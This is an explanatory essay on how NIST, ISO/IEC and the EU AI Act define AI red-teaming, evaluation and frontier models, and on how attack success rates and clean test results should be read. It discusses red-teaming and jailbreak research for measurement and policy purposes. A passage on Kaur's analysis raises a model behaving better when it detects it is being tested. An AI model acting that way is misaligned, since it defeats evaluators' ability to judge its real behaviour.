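# How NIST, ISO/IEC and EU documents define red-teaming, evaluation and frontier models

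## What is an official definition, and which bodies write them?

An official definition states what a word means in a particular law, technical standard or piece of government guidance. Anyone applying the document has to use that meaning, even if the word means something different elsewhere. Legislators have long defined words such as "vehicle" and "adult" this way. Standards committees do the same for engineers. In July 2026, for example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published vocabularies for cranes, lasers and mine drilling (ISO, 2026).

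Officials have begun to define artificial intelligence terms that researchers still argue about, including "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "frontier model". The most important texts come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ISO and its sister body the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the European Union.

### The terms

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. For example, a bank might hire a security firm to break into one of its branches, or a tester might pose as a chemistry teacher to get a poison recipe from a chatbot. People disagree about what else the word requires, and some say a red team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, with what means and to what end. The EU's AI Act mainly uses the term "adversarial testing" and gives red-teaming as an example of it.

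A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do, rather than what it usually does or how safe it is. For example, testers might give a model a hundred broken programs and count how many it repairs. That count depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. NIST includes evaluation in a broader category, "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV.

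A frontier model is one at or near the most advanced level of its time, so a model can lose the label without changing, as newer models overtake it. This makes it hard for lawmakers to attach duties to the category, and much of the official work has gone into related terms. ISO and IEC define a foundation model as one that people can use for, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The AI Act has a legal category of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks. Within that category is a class of systemic-risk models, which have "high-impact capabilities" and carry extra duties. One sign of such capabilities under the Act is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. These labels overlap, but each covers a different set of models.

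### Who writes the definitions, and who has to follow them

NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary. It gains legal force only through other bodies, for instance when an agency writes it into a contract or a legislature cites it in a statute. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works on advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page still lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the change under the old name.

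ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024)). Its members are national standards bodies. The American body runs the secretariat, and in late 2024 the heads of the working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, a consumers' federation and the European trade unions as liaison organisations, which take part but have no vote. EU officials can therefore follow the drafting of wording that may later matter to EU law.

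SC 42's vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually cited as ISO/IEC 22989. It came out in July 2022, and its stated uses include writing other standards. ISO charges for most standards but provides this one for free, which SC 42 had supported at its Berlin meeting in April 2023. Following it is voluntary too, and the British edition, BSI's *Information technology* (2022), warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

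The EU's position is different, because the AI Act is law. It binds companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based, and one that misjudges whether a definition covers its model can face a fine. Around the Act sit several texts with less force:

- The European Commission has issued guidelines on which models and companies the general-purpose rules cover. They bind no court, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final reading of the Act. But the Commission enforces these rules, so its reading is the one a company meets first.
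- The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary route to compliance. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. One that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance some other way.
- Harmonised standards come from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it enjoys a "presumption of conformity": the authorities start from the assumption that it meets whatever legal requirements the standard covers.

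CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023. Adoption alone does not make a standard harmonised or create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

### How a draft becomes a standard

An ISO text passes through a series of votes, which ISO describes in its guide for members. A new project needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members (the countries that have signed up to do the work). At least five of them must also actively support the project and nominate experts. Those experts write the working drafts as individuals, not as national delegates. After the committee has commented on the text, ISO sends it to all its member bodies for about three months, in what is called the enquiry stage.

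The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If a committee has 30 participating members and 40 countries vote, at least 20 of the 30 must vote yes, and eleven votes against, from any of the 40, would defeat the draft. The guide then describes a final two-month ballot, though Standards Norway (2024) explains that an approved draft goes straight to publication unless the committee's leadership wants that extra vote.

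The procedure doesn't require anyone to test a definition against evidence, though experts may well argue about evidence in the working group. Agreement is a sensible thing to want from a standard, but a successful ballot establishes only that enough countries can accept the wording, not that the definition is accurate.

SC 42's draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds seventeen entries to the 2022 vocabulary, which predates ChatGPT by four months. The new entries include "large language model", "prompt", "token" and "foundation model". There is no entry for red-teaming, capability evaluation or frontier model. National bodies voted on the draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025. ISO warns on the cover that the text "may not be referred to as an International Standard until published as such".

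The amendment's progress since then is less clear. The Serbian standards institute lists it under its full title, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), at stage 40.60 as of 18 November 2025. The entry was the same in May 2026. In ISO's table of stage codes, 40.60 means "close of voting", which doesn't indicate the result. ISO's list of texts sent to ballot in July 2026 includes neither a new draft nor a final draft of the amendment. A catalogue page for the ISO/IEC draft marks it "Not Published" and gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. Unless SC 42 has published it early, the amendment is still a draft in December 2026, and its wording could still change.

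In a letter to its committees, ISO (2026) said that from 5 October 2026 it would cancel projects that do not reach approval within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for standards and their amendments. The German standards body's record, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), dates the start of the project for this draft to 24 May 2024. If ISO counts from about the same date (it may not, and the letter allows for transitional arrangements), the 36 months end in May 2027, two months after the planned publication. SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* on 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first amendment closed.

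### How bodies borrow each other's definitions

Committees usually take some of their definitions from other documents. In the draft amendment, the entry for "probability distribution" ends with a source tag citing ISO 10303-2, a vocabulary for exchanging product data between engineering programs, so readers can trace the wording to its origin. Borrowing a definition written with manufacturing in mind does no harm for a term as settled as "probability distribution", but it might for a less settled one.

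National and European standards bodies also adopt whole standards, including the definitions in them. ISO/IEC 22989 became a British Standard in September 2022 and a European one in June 2023, after which BSI renumbered the British edition to match. For the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the committees are working in parallel from the start. DIN lists a German committee, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, and SC 42 as responsible for the same draft.

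Governments and standards bodies also borrow definitions from each other. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 adapted its description of an AI system from an OECD recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989. The word "adapted" in a source note matters because a small change of wording can change what the term covers. Text can also move from NIST to standards bodies. NIST (2025) described a pilot scheme of "zero drafts", in which it writes a text with public comment and then submits it to a private standards organisation as a proposed voluntary standard. One of the first two topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and NIST meant the document to fit with ISO/IEC's standards on AI testing.

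So wording that an agency wrote as guidance can end up in a standard, which a regulator can then cite. On the cover of the draft amendment, ISO reminds voters that they may have to consider a draft as a text that national regulations could one day cite.

### What kind of definition is it?

Whether a definition is good depends on what its writers wanted it to do. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, so it can be false, as it would be if it defined "bachelor" as "married man". A stipulative definition is a decision to use a word in a certain way, as when a contract provides that "the house" means 12 Mill Lane. It is neither true nor false, though it can be clumsy or misleading. An operational definition specifies a concept by the procedure used to measure it. For example, a clinic might count any temperature reading above 38°C as a fever.

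Legal definitions are mostly stipulations that have legal consequences. In many countries, a person becomes an adult at eighteen and can then sign for a loan. A study of the teenage brain might show that eighteen was a poor choice, but it couldn't show that the statute is false. A single legal text can also mix several kinds of definition. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company may try to rebut that presumption, so the number is evidence of those capabilities rather than an operational definition of them.

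ISO's drafters also follow the rule that a definition should be able to replace its term in a sentence. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* (2015) calls this the "Principle of Substitution". In the draft amendment, for example, SC 42 defines a token as a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful". That definition can replace the term in "The model read 500 tokens", though the result is awkward. The rule tests whether a definition fits grammatically, not whether it is accurate. Many tokens are fragments such as "ing" or a comma, which an engineer might hesitate to call meaningful.

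"Generative AI" does worse. In the draft it is the "research and development of mechanisms, methodologies and applications of generative AI systems", in other words a field of study. Put that into "she wrote the letter with generative AI" and the sentence falls apart. It fits badly even within the draft, where a note on foundation models mentions uses that "do not necessarily involve generative AI" and plainly means the technology. As a report of how people talk, then, the definition is wrong. As a stipulation it is allowed, and merely inconvenient. (SC 42 has other tidying to do before publication: another note on foundation models directs readers to entry 3.3.20 for "self-supervised machine learning", and entry 3.3.20 is "large language model".)

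Drafters can make clear that they are setting a word's meaning only for their own document. The AI Act's list of definitions opens with "For the purposes of this Regulation", and writers of guidance sometimes use a more explicit phrase, such as "for the purposes of these guidelines only". If a company's testing falls outside one document's definition of "red-teaming", the company can still use the word for that testing in its research papers, and it may still have a duty under another document that defines the word more broadly.

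However, someone who copies a definition into a new text usually takes the term, the wording and perhaps a clause number, but omits the limiting phrase, which is in a preamble or a footnote. Readers of the new text then can't tell that the definition was only meant as a convenient label, and may take it for an account of what red-teaming or a frontier model really is.

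## What counts as red-teaming, and does the definition fit the practice?

By the 1960s the US military called the people who modelled Soviet behaviour a "red team", while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) contrasts security red-teaming with penetration testing, in which experts try to find any way into a system. A security red team starts from a particular adversary and looks for the weaknesses that adversary would exploit. For example, if a bank fears a dishonest cashier, its red team works with a cashier's keys and passwords.

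NIST's older glossary entry for "red team" keeps this meaning. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body, and describes a group of people authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attacks on an organisation's security. They do this to show the effects of a successful attack and which defences work.

But an AI system can also fail when nobody is attacking it. For example, a chatbot might give worse career advice to people with foreign names. The first official US definition of AI red-teaming, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, covers such failures.

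### The executive order and NIST's copies of it

The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It adds that the testing often happens in a controlled environment and with the developers, and that dedicated red teams "most often" do it, using adversarial methods. Its examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Because the order says only "often" and "most often", any structured test that looks for flaws in an AI system meets the definition, even without adversarial methods or a dedicated team.

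This wording had legal consequences for a time. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order required developers of large foundation models to report to the government the results of tests conducted under NIST's red-teaming guidance. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the definition remains in NIST's publications.

NIST documents still use the order's definition, either in full or in part. SP 800-218A, NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure software development for AI, credits the order for its glossary entry on AI red-teaming but prints only the first sentence of the definition. The online glossary entry, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, has the same sentence and cites SP 800-218A as its source. That sentence doesn't mention an adversary or a red team, or give an example of a flaw. A later draft on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use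 Foundation Models* (2025), prints both sentences and still cites the order, although it came out in the month the order was revoked.

The definition covers the same activities without the second sentence, which only describes what is typical. Cutting it may even have been good drafting, since only the first sentence can replace the term in running text, although NIST kept the follow-up sentence for "dual-use foundation model" (the order's category for large models that could endanger security) in the same glossary. But the shortened definition no longer gives readers any way to tell a typical case of red-teaming from a marginal one.

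The body of SP 800-218A lists red-teaming as one of six kinds of test that developers can run on AI models, alongside unit testing (checking small pieces of code one at a time), integration testing, penetration testing, use case testing and adversarial testing. But under the glossary's definition, all six are red-teaming, because each is a structured effort to find flaws.

*AI Red Teaming*, a blog post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines red-teaming as the "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and places it within TEVV. This definition doesn't mention an adversary, but unlike the executive order's, it requires an outsider to do the testing. The Chief Digital and AI Office of the US Defense Department has a looser definition. Its lexicon describes red-teaming as an "evolving term" for any of several exercises that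 look for vulnerabilities or bugs. The entry cites the executive order, in which red teams typically adopt adversarial methods, but its own wording is that they "may adopt" them.

### The European Union and ISO/IEC

The AI Act defines neither adversarial testing nor red-teaming. Article 55 obliges the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must include, where applicable, a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", so a provider may use its own staff for the testing.

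The code of practice doesn't settle the meaning of red-teaming either. Its safety and security chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as examples of how to evaluate a model, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It covers independence separately, usually requiring signatories to bring in outside evaluators as well, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one.

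ISO and IEC appear to have no published definition of red-teaming yet. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary has no heading on it, and the draft amendment doesn't add the term. A separate document, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-7), will cover red-teaming. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. Its scope includes definitions and terminology, the choice of risks and objectives, methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, and procedures for documenting and reporting the findings. It applies to all types of AI system, and its methods are to follow ISO/IEC's existing software testing standards "as appropriate".

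SC 42 registered the Part 7 project on 15 April 2025. A German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still showed it as an approved work item in August 2026, an early stage well before the enquiry vote. A joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering, is drafting it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text, will build on Part 7 and use red-teaming as one of its methods.

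The table sets the wordings side by side.

| Text | Does it require an adversary? | Which failures does it cover? | Who tests? | What counts as a finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's cybersecurity entry, "red team" | Yes | Security only | A group of people with permission | The impact of a successful attack, or a defence that works |
| Executive Order 14110 and NIST's misuse draft | No, but adversarial methods are typical | All kinds | Anyone, though usually a dedicated team | Any flaw or vulnerability, with examples |
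| NIST's SP 800-218A and NIST's online glossary | No | All kinds | Anyone | Any flaw or vulnerability, without examples |
| Spring and Bawa (CISA) | No | Safety and security | A third party | No criterion |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | No | All kinds | A red team, inside or outside | Any vulnerability or bug |
| EU AI Act, "adversarial testing" | Only in the word "adversarial" | Systemic risks | The developer, outsiders or both | No criterion |
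| EU code of practice | Only in the word "adversarial" | Systemic risks | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No criterion |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |

### One test under every definition

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in its own offices shortly before release. One program sends the chatbot 10,000 hostile prompts, and a second program grades the answers. Two employees then read the answers that the second program flagged.

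This test counts as red-teaming under the executive order and all of NIST's AI texts because it is a structured search for flaws. The order's phrase "in collaboration with developers" suggests that the testers are people other than the developers, but the word "often" makes that optional. The Defense Department's entry also covers the test. Under SP 800-218A, it would be red-teaming even if the prompts were friendly, such as 10,000 questions about train times, graded for accuracy.

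Under CISA's definition, this test isn't red-teaming because the developer tested its own model. If the developer paid an outside firm to run the same program with the same prompts, it would count as red-teaming, although the model's answers would be the same. The tester's independence affects how far to trust the result, since a company with a release date has a motive to grade leniently. The EU code shows that drafters can ask for independence without making it part of the definition.

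NIST's cybersecurity entry also excludes the test, because nobody in the example is imitating a particular adversary and the target is a model rather than an organisation's defences.

In the EU, the test counts as adversarial testing, which Annex XI expressly allows developers to do internally. Whether it is also red-teaming makes no legal difference. The test might still fall short of the duty in Article 55. If all 10,000 prompts were meant to make the chatbot swear, for example, the developer would have learned nothing about systemic risks such as help with biological weapons.

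So the developer can truthfully say that it has red-teamed its chatbot, and cite NIST. A customer who learned the term from CISA would believe that outsiders did the testing.

### What red teams have done in practice

Feffer and colleagues compared the executive order's definition with what companies and researchers were doing at the time. They examined six exercises found through public reports and news stories: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers by the risk studied and the approach used. The models are now several generations old, so the results describe past practice, but they come from the period when officials wrote the definition.

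The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some were language models. Two companies tested for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, one of which came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Some early work called red-teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do, which is closer to a capability evaluation. All six exercises found problems, including some that more systematic methods had missed, and none led the developer to withhold the model. That last result is hard to interpret because the developers may have fixed the problems, and the public reports often gave too little detail to tell.

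The papers varied as much. In 42 of them, AI models helped to write or grade the tests, and in another 14 a search program looked for inputs that would make a model fail. In 20, people worked by hand, and 28 targeted a specific component or weak point. The 10,000-prompt test is ordinary in this literature, although NIST's cybersecurity entry excludes it. The survey probably overstates the confusion about the word, because Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety comes from papers that may not describe their work as red-teaming. The six exercises are better evidence because their reports used the term.

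Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by whether people agree that the outputs they studied are harmful. Sixty-nine dealt only with contested harms, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the team considered uncontroversial, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. So in most of this research, someone had to decide what counted as a finding before testing could begin, and another person might have decided differently.

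Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) take up that point in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System*. They argue that researchers should study the people and institutions around a test as well as the test itself, including who does the work and whose values determine what is harmful. Red-teamers may spend their days writing and reading abusive material, and the paper draws on research about social media moderators, some of whom suffered psychological harm from similar work. A definition may not need to cover working conditions, but values are harder to leave out, because the official wordings rely on "flaw", "harmful" and "undesirable" without indicating who decides what they cover.

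### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha et al., 2025) proposes returning to the older meaning of red-teaming by treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. It argues that AI teams would gain an established way of imitating realistic adversaries, formal rules about what testers may do, and reusable tools. Security teams would have to learn about failures peculiar to AI, including bugs that no patch can fully remove.

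Writing for CISA, Spring and Bawa make the related argument that AI is a kind of software, so its testers shouldn't reinvent methods that software engineers have used for four decades. To show that software has always posed dangers to life, they cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software could run operations in the wrong order, which led to several deaths in 1986.

The Therac-25 is a good example for their purpose, but it fits the older meaning of "red team" poorly because it had no attacker. A red team that imitated hackers might have tested the machine for weeks without reproducing the fault. The dispute is over whether failures without an adversary belong in the same exercise as failures with one. A definition that covers both can't require an adversary. If red-teaming excludes failures without one, someone still has to look for them under another name, perhaps with a smaller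 budget.

Requiring an adversary also creates a practical problem, which NIST describes in its misuse draft. Testers may lack the time, money or rare expertise of a real attacker, and imitating one faithfully can itself be dangerous or unethical, as it would be to make a volatile chemical to check whether a chatbot's instructions work. For the gravest harms, testers often have to use safe substitutes, so a strict definition would need to specify how closely a substitute must resemble the real thing.

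### Can attack success rates be compared?

Teams often summarise a red-teaming exercise by its attack success rate, the share of their attempts to get harmful output that succeeded. Companies and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new version improves on the old. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often can't support such claims.

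Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with survival rates in medicine. If doctors compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, the new drug might look better only because its patients had had less time to die. Attack success rates also need a common basis, so the researchers define a threat model with three parts: a criterion for what counts as a harmful response, a range of harmful goals from which testers draw their prompts, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared and each exercise measures its quantity accurately.

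Published work fails the first of these conditions surprisingly often. In one study, a new attack method scored 0.89 against 0.31 for an older method on the same model. But the new method produced 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the best of them was harmful, whereas the older method produced only one. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two similar models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings they tested, so the apparent gains from changing the settings depended on counting many tries as one.

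The same thing could happen with the 10,000 prompts. One developer might send 10,000 different requests once each, and another might send 25 requests 400 times each. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the first developer reports a success rate of about 1%. The second, counting a request as successful if any try works, reports about 98%. The models are equally safe, and both exercises meet NIST's definition.

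Grading can mislead as well. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. If the grader catches a fraction TPR of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If two models each give harmful answers half the time, a grader that is right 80% of the time on both can still make one look considerably more dangerous. On model A, the grader might catch 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones, for a reported rate of 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On model B, it might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, for a reported rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with the same totals and note that researchers rarely check a grader's accuracy separately for each model.

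Sometimes the prompts are flawed. One large study used 160 "harmful" prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts in its category for forbidden political activity, answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly acceptable. The study had reported success rates above 0.80 in that category as a failure of the models' safeguards.

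These criticisms apply to exercises that produce numbers for comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming has another purpose. A team may only want to show that a certain failure is possible, and one reproducible example is enough for that, however the team found it.

### What does a clean result show?

Suppose that all 10,000 prompts produce harmless answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, works out how much a result like this should change anyone's mind. The method compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the risk is too high and the model fails at some rate p. Under the second, the risk is acceptable and the rate is lower, for instance p/2. After n clean prompts, the odds in favour of the high-risk hypothesis shrink by this factor:

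((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

If the high rate is one failure in 1,000 prompts, 10,000 clean prompts divide the odds that the risk is too high by about 150, which is strong evidence of safety. If the high rate is one in 100,000, they multiply the odds by about 0.95, which would lower a 50% confidence that the risk is too high to just under 49%. For 10,000 clean prompts to at least halve the odds, the high rate has to be above roughly 1.4 in 10,000. At a service with a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would still mean a thousand failures daily.

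By the same arithmetic, finding a failure can be evidence that a model fails less often than feared. Suppose the test produces exactly one failure, and the question is whether the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The test would produce about ten failures on average at the higher rate and about five at the lower, so a single failure is roughly 75 times more likely at the lower rate. The failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output. A company that reports "one vulnerability found" could mean that the model can produce the output or that it does so less often than feared, and under NIST's definition both count as the result of red-teaming.

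Kaur's calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, so 10,000 small variations on twenty ideas provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent prompts. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble what the model will meet in use. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, more prompts may add little evidence about its behaviour in use.

A red team's skill can make up for a small number of tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If that team fails, its one campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, where the high failure rate is one in 1,000. If the team would succeed against 90% of both, its failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Nobody knows these percentages for a real team, and Kaur's are invented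 to show the principle. To estimate them, researchers would have to try the team on a range of models already known to be safe or unsafe. Still, the illustration is a good argument against judging a red-teaming exercise by the number of prompts.

### What the definitions leave open

None of the official definitions of AI red-teaming requires a threat model. NIST comes closest in its misuse draft, which has a glossary entry for "threat profile". A profile describes the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model and how harm would follow. But the glossary's entry for AI red-teaming doesn't mention threat profiles, so a test without one still counts as red-teaming.

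The definition also doesn't specify how much effort is required, so a half-hour session with a crowdworker and a seven-month campaign by experts can both count as structured efforts to find flaws. NIST's draft addresses this difference elsewhere, under "margin of safety", a buffer that a developer may leave because real attackers could have more time, resources and knowledge than the red team. To choose a sensible buffer, the developer would need to record how much time and expertise its red team had.

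Coverage is the share of possible problems that a test looked for. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kinds of harm because those were easy to produce. They could record many successful attacks this way while leaving whole areas untested. Feffer and colleagues recommend that red teams name the important risks they knowingly left out.

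The definitions also lack a stopping rule. Suppose the developer's first run of 10,000 hostile prompts produces twelve failures. The developer trains the model on those twelve prompts, runs all 10,000 again and gets no failures. It can now report a perfect score on 10,000 hostile prompts, and every definition that covers the first run also covers the second. But the model was trained on the prompts it had failed, so the score is poor evidence of how it would handle prompts that aren't on the list. Readers could discount the score properly only if the developer disclosed the first run.

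A reasonable reply to these complaints is that officials defined a young practice broadly so that its methods could develop. The Defense Department's phrase "evolving term" suggests as much. If the executive order had required teams of people, it would have ruled out tests in which AI models attack other models, which were already common in research at the time. A mandatory threat model could also do harm if it kept testers from looking for problems nobody had predicted. According to Feffer and colleagues, precise instructions can bias testers towards problems a company already has in mind, but vague ones can produce findings with little bearing on actual use.

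The reply is a good defence of open methods but a weaker defence of silence about what a team did, since a developer can test in any way it likes and still publish the threat it had in mind, the hours it spent, the areas it skipped and the reason it stopped. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for such reports, covering the version of the model, the make-up of the team, whether the team's resources match those of a real adversary, and who gets to see the results. TS 42119-7 could turn questions like these into a common reporting format, since its scope includes documentation. However, according to their scopes, Part 7 is guidance while Part 8 will contain requirements, so a developer that follows Part 7 may still be free to omit the answers.

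## What is an evaluation, and does it measure a capability?

Red-teaming is one kind of evaluation, and official texts also differ on what "evaluation" means. A developer whose chatbot correctly answers 160 of 200 science questions could claim that it scored 80% on the test, or that it can reason about science. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes the first claim as being about a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, and the second as being about a construct, an abstract quality that the tester has to infer. Official texts describe the test in some detail, but few define the capability it is meant to measure, and NIST itself uses the word "capability" in three ways.

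### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a planned standard, explains how the four terms in TEVV relate. Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a documented method to judge whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. Testing is one such method, in which the evaluator follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure a characteristic. The developer's 200 questions are a test in this sense. Interviews with twenty users about whether the chatbot's explanations make sense could be part of an evaluation, but they aren't a test.

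Verification is an evaluation that checks a product against its specification, and validation is one that checks it against its users' needs. Suppose a hospital orders a program that summarises patients' records in under 100 words. If the summaries are 90 words long but leave out allergies, which the hospital forgot to mention in the contract, the program passes verification but fails validation. Validating a system therefore requires knowing who will use it and for what. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't know this, so calling a model "validated" means little unless someone specifies the use.

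NIST took these meanings of verification and validation from ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management, and adapted its meaning of testing from the ISO 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment. Machine-learning engineers use the words differently. In ISO/IEC 22989, "validation data" are the data developers use to compare candidate models, and "test data" are the data they use to assess the final one. A model can therefore do well on validation data before anyone has validated it for any use. NIST considers the similar ambiguity in "test data" harmless as long as readers can tell the two senses apart. That seems right for engineers, but other readers may find it harder to tell which sense is meant.

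SC 42 and its partner committee SC 7 also start from ordinary software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), the final draft of technical specification TS 42119-2, explains how existing software-testing standards apply to AI systems. It has sections on test levels, test types, coverage measures, and special tests for data quality and AI models, but none on capability. Software testers usually know what a program should do and check whether it does it, which works for a payroll program. But a capability evaluation is partly meant to find out what a model can do that nobody specified, such as help someone make a nerve agent.

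In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to perform "model evaluation". The Act doesn't define that term, although it does define "validation data" and "testing data". Under the code of practice, which partly fills this gap, signatories assess a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and its effects, so a capability evaluation is only part of the assessment. An appendix to the code also requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but doesn't list construct validity by name. Roughly, the three requirements mean that the test itself is free of flaws, the result holds outside the test, and another team repeating the work gets the same result.

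The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions the appendix in a footnote to *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. In July, its British member, the AI Security Institute, published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the guide as the network's first.

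The guide defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", whereas NIST's outline treats it as an activity. The network acknowledges in another footnote that many people call a set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity. So a company that reports "three evaluations" may have run three short lists of questions or conducted three long investigations.

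NIST hasn't settled its own wording either. In August 2026, its project page still listed its standard for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) as a draft outline. That month NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments on the definitions of those four terms until 6 October. The draft describes a four-stage method for an organisation to build its own assessment from a set of "Events" and "Tools". In November, NIST requested comments on a third draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the amount by which a system improves what its users can do.

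### Three meanings of capability at NIST

NIST's January 2025 draft on misuse, AI 800-1, advises developers to measure capabilities that could help someone cause serious harm. The glossary defines "model performance" as "a model's capability and adaptability to a new task or unseen data". By that definition, a test of performance measures capability, but the glossary has no entry for "capability".

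In ordinary speech, performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, and capability is what they could do. A student with flu may do badly in an exam on a subject she knows well. The glossary doesn't clearly distinguish the two, though the rest of the draft relies on the difference. For example, in a list of challenges, NIST warns that an inexpensive benchmark can suggest that a model has dangerous capabilities when more rigorous and realistic tests don't confirm this.

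AI 700-2, a report on a pilot programme for testing chatbot applications, uses a second meaning (NIST, 2025). It defines capability as the "expected functionality of submitted AI applications for evaluation". One application planned meals. Under this definition, avoiding nuts for a user with an allergy is a capability of that application even if it fails to do so, because the testers expected it. If the application could also write malware, that wouldn't be a capability, because nobody expected it. The definition causes no problems in this pilot, and NIST limits the glossary to that document. It would be unsuitable for tests of dangerous abilities, because it would include expected abilities that a system lacks and exclude unexpected ones that it has.

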